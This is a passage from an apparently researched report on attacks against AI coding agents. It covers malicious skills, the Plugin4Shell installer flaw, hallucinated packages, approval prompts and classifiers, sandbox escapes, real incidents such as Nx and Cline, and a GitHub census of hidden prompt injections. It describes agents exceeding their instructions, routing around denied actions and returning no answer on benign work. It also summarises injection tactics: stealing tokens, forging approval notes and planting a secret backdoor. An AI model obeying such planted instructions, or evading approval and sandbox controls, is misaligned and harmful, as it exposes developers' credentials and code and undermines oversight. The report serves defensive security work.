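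Malicious skills that attackers had published succeeded much less often. Jia and colleagues collected such skills from public sources and ran them on four agents, and only a small fraction of the malicious instructions had the intended effect. The agents refused some instructions and ignored others, particularly those that had little to do with the skill's stated purpose. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the record of the agent's actions showed the intended behaviour, which is a stricter test than accepting an agent's statement that it would act.

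They then built SkillJect, a system that rewrites a malicious skill after each failed attempt, and found that its skills worked substantially better than handwritten ones. The low success rate of the published skills is therefore due more to how poorly they were written than to the safety of the agents. An attacker can test a skill privately on popular agents before publishing it, and SkillJect automates this testing. Defenders can also use skills. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts security guidance written as a skill into the agent's system prompt.

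### Plugin4Shell

One defense against malicious bundles is to have someone trustworthy review a plugin and then ensure that users get exactly the version reviewed. Otherwise, an author can publish a harmless plugin, wait for people to install it and then replace it with a malicious one. Marketplaces guard against this by pinning a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one snapshot of its code. The agent is supposed to install that snapshot even if the author later changes the repository.

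On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins pinned to a specific version. Each agent requested the pinned version but did not check that it had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report the pinned version as installed. The attacker's code could then run on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent could install the substitute without any action by the user.

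The attacker needed control of the repository. According to Digital Matters, this could happen if the author turned malicious, an attacker stole a maintainer's account, or the repository changed hands. AIR's statement that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable counts all exposed agents, whether or not attackers broke into them.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in the software supply chain, the series of people and systems through which code reaches its users. Because the mistake was in the part of the harness that fetched the plugin, a model immune to prompt injection would have been just as exposed, and the vendors could fix the flaw completely with a conventional check. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the check as one extra line that compares the code received with the pin and stops if they differ.

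AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses by late September were uneven:

| Product | Fixed version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR but did not mention it in the release notes |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Microsoft had not shipped a fix |
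| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

A marketplace could not fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine decides which code to fetch. Users therefore had to update the agent itself, and had few cues to do so. Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw and no security advisory from any of the four vendors. A company that relies on the CVE catalogue to find outdated software would have found no entry for this flaw.

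In November, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, GitHub began letting administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to arrive through plugins. This requirement would stop the informal copying that Yang and colleagues described at Transurban. It also makes a company depend more on the plugin installer, the part of Copilot that Plugin4Shell affected.

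### Packages that a model invents

Coding agents also install ordinary software packages, usually from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers sometimes compromise a genuine package, as they did with Nx and Cline. Another risk is package hallucination, in which a language model recommends a package that does not exist. Anyone can register an unused name on these registries, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, which an agent may later install.

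Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models name packages that do not exist in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages they named against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can find likely names by asking a model the same kinds of questions its users ask.

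These rates are a poor guide to current agents, because the models in the main experiment were older and wrote code from memory, whereas a coding agent can search a registry before it installs anything. If the agent tries to install an unregistered name, the installation fails, and it can look for the right package. But once an attacker has registered the name, the agent finds a real entry, perhaps with a convincing description, and has to judge whether the package is trustworthy, for example from its age, its publisher and the other projects that use it. A useful test of current agents would therefore include invented names that somebody has already registered.

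SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a marketplace skill can also affect which packages Claude Code adds to a project. The model follows guidance that the user installed rather than inventing a package name, and the package it chooses can remain in the project after the user removes the skill.

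## Approval prompts, command rules and sandboxes

A malicious instruction in an issue, an error log or a skill usually does harm only once the harness executes the resulting tool call. Coding agents have several controls that can block such a call or limit its effects.

### What each control assumes

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer. It is supposed to stop the agent from doing anything risky without the user's consent. This works only if the prompt describes the action accurately and the user reads and understands it.

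Command rules determine in advance how an agent handles recurring commands. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them. Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode, including the one that skips approvals. But a rule usually checks only a command's text, which may not show what the command will do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, for example, an ordinary request to run the tests also ran the attacker's code.

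Harnesses may also ask the user once whether to trust a project folder. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user agrees. Few people can judge hundreds of files when they open a project, and a later update may bring in someone else's changes. Claude Code limits this trust by ignoring any project setting that would start a session without approval prompts.

Automatic approval gives the decision to a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and most tool calls but not the tool results, so text on a malicious web page cannot reach it directly. It does not receive the agent's explanations either, because they could lead it to a bad decision. It does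 receive CLAUDE.md, so it depends on that file being trustworthy.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can access while it runs, and applies the same limits to any other program the command starts, so the sandbox doesn't have to predict what the command will do. The sandbox's designers still have to choose the right limits, and nothing outside the sandbox should act on files the agent has written inside it without checking them.

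### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code relies mainly on a model's judgement, while OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox and asks the user when the agent needs to go beyond it. The table covers interactive sessions on a developer's machine and is based on Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026 and OpenAI's from June and September.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
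|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky actions | A classifier ("auto mode") | The user |
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | The classifier reviews the command | Off unless the user approves it |
| Edits inside the project | Allowed, with some exceptions | Allowed, with some exceptions |
| Edits outside the project | The classifier reviews them | The user must approve them |
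| The agent's own settings folder | The classifier reviews most changes | Read-only |

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and later for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, where the harness denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

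OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the Codex defaults above for folders under version control, where a user can inspect and undo changes, and read-only access elsewhere. In September OpenAI still advised users to start with the mode that asks for approval, but it had withdrawn a stricter option in August. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the stricter option asked about every command that could change something, even when the sandbox already contained the command.

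### How well people review requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do examine some proposals.

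Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

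Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and developers might take more care with their own machines. Anthropic published the results to justify its new default, and did not report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Even so, the gap makes routine approval look like a weak defence.

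*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At that rate, a user would see 50 prompts in about 700 actions, which an agent can reach in a few large tasks. If checking each prompt properly took 30 seconds, 50 prompts would take 25 minutes and all 720 would take six hours. An agent that asks before most commands because it has no sandbox would produce many more prompts.

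Few people will check that many requests carefully, and doing so would reduce the time an agent saves. Human review is probably more useful for a few larger decisions, such as approving a plan, accepting the finished changes or releasing them to the public. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How often automatic approval fails

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review, which has a separate agent judge requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

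Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their systems failed to stop:

| System and date | Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% before changes |
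| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | The same, plus deletion and tampering | 9.8% |

These tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a pull request does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses in the last row to actions that were not serious enough to block.

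Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which an early version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the harness allowed without running the classifier. The test is better evidence about unclear permissions than about plainly malicious commands, but it shows that the system's accuracy depends on which actions the classifier checks as well as how accurately it judges them.

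In Anthropic's March test on real internal traffic, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, or about three in a session of 700 actions. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else, which also gives a misled agent more chances to get an action approved. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass about 20% of the time. Claude Code therefore returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex stops after repeated denials.

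Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that was as serious as damage to a production system and that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

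Neither company presents automatic approval as a guarantee. In its own tests, OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review, which also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. A classifier is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise turn approvals off, but Anthropic acknowledged in March that it could be worse for someone who checks every action.

### Public failures of these controls

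Some failures occur even when the user is attentive and the classifier's judgement is sound. In July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw that let a malicious repository make a coding agent change a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. In several affected tools, the approval prompt showed only the name of a harmless project file. Mascellino (2026) reports in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes.

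Anthropic disputed that the behaviour in Claude Code was a vulnerability, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision. It also said it had introduced mitigations before Wiz's report, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Holding the user responsible is reasonable when the prompt is accurate, but a user cannot meaningfully approve a change to a file that the prompt does not identify. Wiz recommended that vendors determine which file an edit will actually change before asking for approval, and warn the user if that file is outside the project.

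An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to remove the controls on it. CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025, let GitHub Copilot change a settings file in Visual Studio Code and turn off its approval prompts. In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of flaws that let agents use long-standing features of code editors to leak data or run code. Several vendors released patches, and Anthropic responded with a security warning.

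Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven findings by Pillar Security, most of which involve files or services that the agent was allowed to use:

| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A rule treated a command as safe because of its name, although its options could make it do more | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
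| Cursor | An editor extension ran a program that the agent had changed | Cursor fixed it |
| Cursor | The editor's version-control feature trusted project data that the agent had written | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from project settings outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could pass work to a more privileged program on the same machine | Fixed, with a public advisory |
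| Google Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Google Antigravity | The sandbox blocked a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Google considered the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit because the user would have to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google had not patched either one. The need for the user's trust is a weak reason to leave the flaws unpatched, because developers often open unfamiliar repositories.

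Pillar sells a product that monitors what happens to files that agents write, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the flaws it found have conventional causes, and vendors have fixed five of the seven. Cohen and colleagues recommend sandboxes that block everything the designers have not allowed. They also recommend applying the same limits to other programs when those programs run files the agent has changed.

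### What a sandbox still limits

Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library runs an agent in a working sandbox that confines commands to the project folder and blocks the network. If the agent reads the stranger's issue and follows a malicious instruction in it, its commands still cannot alter the maintainer's other projects or send a password to the attacker. However persuasive the instruction is, the operating system enforces these limits regardless of the model's output.

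Anthropic says the sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. A misled agent could send out the maintainer's login keys if the network were open, or change other parts of the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access if files were unprotected. When a project needs the network, the list of permitted addresses matters. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that allowing a broad site such as GitHub could give stolen data a way out, and that the sandbox did not inspect the contents of encrypted connections. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

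The sandbox also has to cover the agent's tools. In October Anthropic stated that Claude Code's sandbox applied only to shell commands. The agent's file and web tools, and tool servers on the same machine, ran outside it. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code ran commands without it by default. The agent could also ask to repeat a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the user or the classifier then decided whether to allow it. Administrators can turn off both exceptions, or run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine so that one boundary covers all its tools.

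Neither limit stops the misled agent from damaging the project itself. A vulnerability the agent adds to the calendar library can take effect once the maintainer publishes the code or runs it outside the sandbox.

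## Attacks found in real use

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. Since July 2025 several have also reached people who had agreed to no test, although they differ a good deal in how much harm they did and in who has confirmed it:

| Incident | What is established | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | An attempt that failed, confirmed by the company | None, because the malicious code could not call it |
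| Nx packages, August 2025 | Theft of developers' credentials | The malware tried to make it search for valuable files |
| Cline package, February 2026 | An unauthorized release with mild effects | It probably gave an outsider a way to the publishing credentials |
| Planted AGENTS.md, October 2026 | One security company's report of an attempt on one machine | It tried to install a malicious package |
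| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | The company admits sending the prompts; no known loss of data | It received instructions to disclose details of the user's machine |

### Malware that called on agents

In the Amazon Q and Nx incidents, attackers got malicious code onto developers' machines by conventional means. The code then tried to use a coding agent on the machine.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. According to the CVE entry, which Tenable reproduces, the code ran when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon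 Q's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) says the aim was to delete users' files and cloud resources.

A syntax error in the attacker's code prevented the call, so the agent did nothing, and nobody knows whether it would have obeyed the attacker's instructions. AWS found no changes to its services or to customers' systems, withdrew the release and replaced the credentials. It did not say in its bulletin how many people had installed the release.

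The attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, did cause harm. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) put Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an injection vulnerability in a GitHub Actions workflow, a conventional flaw that involved no model. Attackers used it to steal a token for publishing on npm, and on 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Strumpflohner says the exposure lasted four hours, while Kurmi (2025) says it lasted just over five.

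The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. Nx's security advisory, in a copy hosted by Mondoo, describes code that scanned the machine for credentials and posted them to a repository in the victim's GitHub account. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports the theft of thousands of developer credentials. The code also checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the code tried to run these agents with a setting that turned off their built-in protections.

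It is unclear how much the agents contributed to the thefts. The malware could search for secrets by itself, so developers without an agent installed were still at risk, and the number of stolen credentials does not measure how often agents followed the malware's instructions. Approval prompts offered little protection because malware with the developer's privileges can start an agent in a mode that skips them.

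Both incidents are borderline cases of prompt injection. The instructions did not come from the user, but the malware put them where the user's request normally goes. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from other text would have taken them for the user's.

### Cline: an issue title and a missed token

The Cline incident is closer to the attacks on automated workflows. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up a workflow in December 2025 in which Claude sorted new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands, so an attacker could write an issue title that led Claude to run the attacker's code.

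The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache with the nightly workflow that published new versions. GitHub keeps files in this cache to speed up later jobs. An attacker who controlled the first workflow could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly workflow, which held the publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the report on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page that staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

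On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose skill marketplace Koi had audited that month. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day.

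Cline checked every release since December across its distribution channels and found no other unauthorized one. It says that nobody took user data and that OpenClaw, a legitimate project, posed no security risk. The claim about user data matters more than the one about OpenClaw, because an assistant that can act on a user's machine is not trivial to install without asking, even if it contains no malware.

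The publisher's identity and part of the attack route are unknown. Cline's account explains how an attacker could get from an issue title to the npm token, but does not identify an issue used this way. Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly workflow, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also connects the release with Khan's finding. Prompt injection was therefore probably the first step. The release also depended on two ordinary failures: Cline left a report unanswered for more than five weeks, and it did not test a token it thought it had revoked. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now tests each revoked credential directly.

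### A planted instruction file in a Downloads folder

The evidence for the October 2026 case comes almost entirely from the company that found it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it got there.

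Forever proposes that a website put the file in the Downloads folder, because a web page can make a browser save a file there without a click. The company built a page that does this. Security engineer Marc David notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless file. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking, though they show a notification. Brave asked first. The demonstration makes the route plausible, but it is unknown whether anyone used it against this customer. The attack also needs the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder, which people may do to tidy it or to work on a file they just downloaded.

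Forever then ran the planted file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine. David reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file led Codex to change its machine-wide settings, so the attack would have affected later sessions in other folders. For Claude Code, Forever wrote its own instruction file with a different aim and obtained a login token in about half of its tests. The two rates can't be used to compare the products, although Forever did find Claude harder to fool.

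It is also unclear what the package would have done to the customer. It belongs to a campaign that infects Windows machines, but the planted file used a Mac program to start the installation. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, says that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, but David could not check that figure. The case is one company's account of one machine, but the agent acted on the planted file during a real user's session, which most reports of attacks do not show.

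### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026, injected instructions came from a company whose service the user had chosen. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when ordinary queries began to return errors containing a long text addressed to the agent. The text requested the computer's login name and public network address, the email address on the developer's code changes, the location of the project's repository, and the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools.

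Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such responses. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests from an agent, and said it would no longer send countermeasures as prompts. The request rate does not fully explain the responses, because the developer also got one after a single request, provided it carried the official tool's exact identifying string. Another user of the same forum could not reproduce this.

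The developer sent none of the information. There is no public evidence that any other agent sent it, and the company has not said whether it received any or how many customers got the prompts. The list contained no passwords, but an attacker would want to know an agent's instructions, limits and tools before writing an injection for it. Fu and colleagues' experiments with error messages had also shown two months earlier that the route was effective. The developer checked the server's identity and found it genuine, as any other developer would have.

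### A census of hidden text on GitHub

News reports are a poor guide to how often people attempt such attacks. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware published a count of attempts on GitHub. They collected 142.7 million items. About 95 million were every public issue and pull request that users created from June to September 2026. About 47.6 million more were issues, pull requests, comments and reviews going back to August 2025, taken from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

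They first tried searching one month of this material for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they had removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. Many were coincidental English, and others came from people reporting, discussing or testing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for concealment instead of wording. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub never displays, and narrowed the results in several steps:

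| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, leaving aside routine markers from known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Validated by hand as text directed at AI agents | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide templates for new issues or pull requests that contain hidden guidance for contributors, and GitHub copies that guidance into every new item. The models received only the title and the hidden text, so they could not distinguish template text from text the contributor had written. Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. Without this step, they would have attributed thousands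 of projects' own notes to outsiders.

People then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items, looking at the full page, the repository and, where necessary, its code. They rejected 1,901 as false positives or owners' tests of their own agents. They dropped another 1,028 markers because only conventional software read them or because the reviewers could not find anything that did. The other rejected items were 30 attacks on workflow scripts that involved no agent and 11 declared security tests.

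The stronger model was especially bad at identifying attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. They judged 830 to be no finding at all and 101 to be instructions that projects had written for their own agents in language that resembled an attack. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a milder category, for a total of 43. A count based on the model's labels would have been about 24 times too high, even after the template check, which is a reason to be wary of any total based on automatic detection alone.

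In the manual review, a second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, including all the attacks found. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed. No person checked the items that the models screened out, so nobody knows how many attacks the models missed. The census also excludes visible instructions in titles, code, commit messages and instruction files, so it would not have counted an issue title like the one that could have started the Cline attack.

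### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo classified hidden text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, regardless of who wrote it.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project instructs or coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| A project restricts or identifies outside agents | 345 | 15% |
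| Attack | 43 | 2% |

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million items. All but four were in issues, usually after a plausible bug report or a small correction. The attackers had three kinds of goal. In 19 cases they wanted the agent's secrets. One of these attacks targeted the agent that finds duplicate issues for Google's Gemini CLI. It tried to get a GitHub token copied to a place where a later workflow step might publish it.

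Another 16 tried to use the agent for some other job. Eleven were copies of the same issue, which one account had posted in different repositories of its own to make visiting agents promote its projects. One of the others targeted a small game whose owner had a coding agent build features that players requested. A player's request included a hidden backdoor that would award the player a million points, and told the agent to keep it secret during review.

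The remaining eight tried to make the agent return a false verdict. In one, the attacker disguised text as an internal note to the agent that sorts issues for a Microsoft project, claiming that the issue had already passed its checks. Such an attack needs no stolen password, because the agent's answer may itself trigger a more powerful workflow.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent run by the project, and the other 19 targeted any agent that read them. Of the 24, 17 targeted agents that sort issues, five targeted agents in automated build or test workflows, and two targeted code-review agents. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine used the names of the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project's workflow.

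Because of this concentration, the rate of one in 3.3 million understates the risk to a prominent project with a public issue-sorting agent, though it offers some reassurance to the maintainer of an obscure library. Most of the items scanned probably never reached an agent with anything worth stealing, whereas the Gemini CLI repository alone received four of the attacks between March and August 2026.

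Some of the people who wrote the attacks may have been researchers. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo kept these six because the services can also receive real secrets. Several attacks targeted companies that pay for vulnerability reports. Half of the 35 attacks whose authors' accounts still existed came from accounts at least 2.8 years old. Nakibly and Babo did not investigate whether any of the attacks succeeded.

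On 10 November, 34 of the attacks were still online with their hidden text unchanged. Eight had been deleted, seven by the account that had posted the promotional issues and only one by an attacked project. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

READMEs contained even fewer attacks. Among the two million repositories with the most stars, 107 had hidden text for AI agents, and only four of those were attacks. The four attacks used two texts, each found in a repository and its renamed copy. One told language models to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training procedure without asking the user. A further sample of 250,000 READMEs from new repositories contained no attacks. Researchers often use invisible Unicode characters in demonstrations, but only one of the hidden texts found in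 READMEs used them, and it was not an attack.

### Projects that instruct their own agents

The largest group of findings, which Nakibly and Babo had not expected, consisted of hidden notes that people or software had left for a project's own agents. These appeared in 178 projects. In 71% of these findings, agents were coordinating with each other. For example, an agent might post a hidden claim on an issue, wait a few seconds and reread the thread, so that two agents did not start the same job. In another 23%, the notes were instructions to the project's AI that came from a maintainer or the project's template, and in 5% the instructions came from an automated workflow.

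Between June and September 2026, this use rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects involved rose from 11 to 69. A few heavy users account for much of it. Two formats, one used by 16 repositories and the other by a single project, accounted for 827 of the 1,519 findings. Without these formats, the category would still be the largest, but it would make up 48% of all findings instead of two thirds. The true volume may be much higher, because agents often coordinate in comments and the census included only a sample of those.

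The notes are ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one in the same format. An agent or script that doesn't check who wrote a note would act on a stranger's as it would on a maintainer's. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, the kinds an attacker would have the most reason to forge. They did not test whether the software that reads these notes checks who wrote them, and none of the attacks they found copied a project's real format. The forged note to Microsoft's sorting agent came closest, but its author had invented the format.

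Nakibly and Babo recommend using a label or status that only maintainers can set for anything that grants permission. If a project keeps its hidden notes, the agent or script should accept them only from trusted accounts. Removing every hidden comment would stop forgeries but also disable the project's own notes.

Hidden text has other harmless uses too, so it is a weak sign of an attack. About 40% of the findings that steered an agent's writing set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer, and 43 of them were just requests for reviews in Japanese. Projects that restricted outside agents mostly told them to leave a section for a human to complete, or to identify themselves. Only 4% of the restrictions that Nakibly and Babo examined closely were traps meant to expose an agent.

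### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the 43 attacks could have worked, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models. Each model received the item's title and raw text, a short description of its job, and four tools, including one for running commands and one for adding labels. The tools were mocks, so the researchers recorded each request without carrying it out. They also ran every item with the hidden text removed, and counted a model as complying only if it did something for the attacker that it did not do without that text.

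| Model | Complied, of 43 | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 to steal secrets. Seven of the eight attacks it complied with targeted agents that sort issues. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

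Terra and Opus had zeros for different reasons. Terra usually ignored the injection and continued its task. Opus returned no answer for 22 items, which protected the secrets but left the work undone. For six items, it returned nothing even after the researchers removed the hidden text.

The setup only roughly approximated the real workflows. Each model gave a single response to each version of an item, so the researchers could judge only the beginning of an attack that needed several steps. They wrote their own short instructions instead of using the projects' actual prompts and harnesses, which might make the models more or less resistant to attack. A model that followed 5% of such attacks would have about a one-in-nine chance of passing all 43 tests if they were independent, and the eleven copies meant that they were not fully independent. No one had tailored the attacks to the five models,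 whereas RyotaK and Microsoft had tailored theirs to Claude Code.

### Comparison with the open web

In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang published a similar study of ordinary web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 sites and found about 3,300 more through two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

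Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 findings per million items with about 13 per million pages on the web. The web figure falls to about 10 without the additional injections from the scanning services. Neither difference means much, because the web study searched for phrases, which misses injections in unusual wording, while the GitHub census searched for concealment, which misses injections in plain view.

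The two studies agree more closely on motive. On the web, as on GitHub, most of the instructions came from owners, and site operators wrote 81% of those found in Common Crawl. Many were meant to keep AI systems from using the content, to detect bots or to improve someone's reputation. The most common template only told the model to produce random numbers. The targets included crawlers, search tools, customer-support agents and hiring systems, so these counts do not measure attacks on coding agents.

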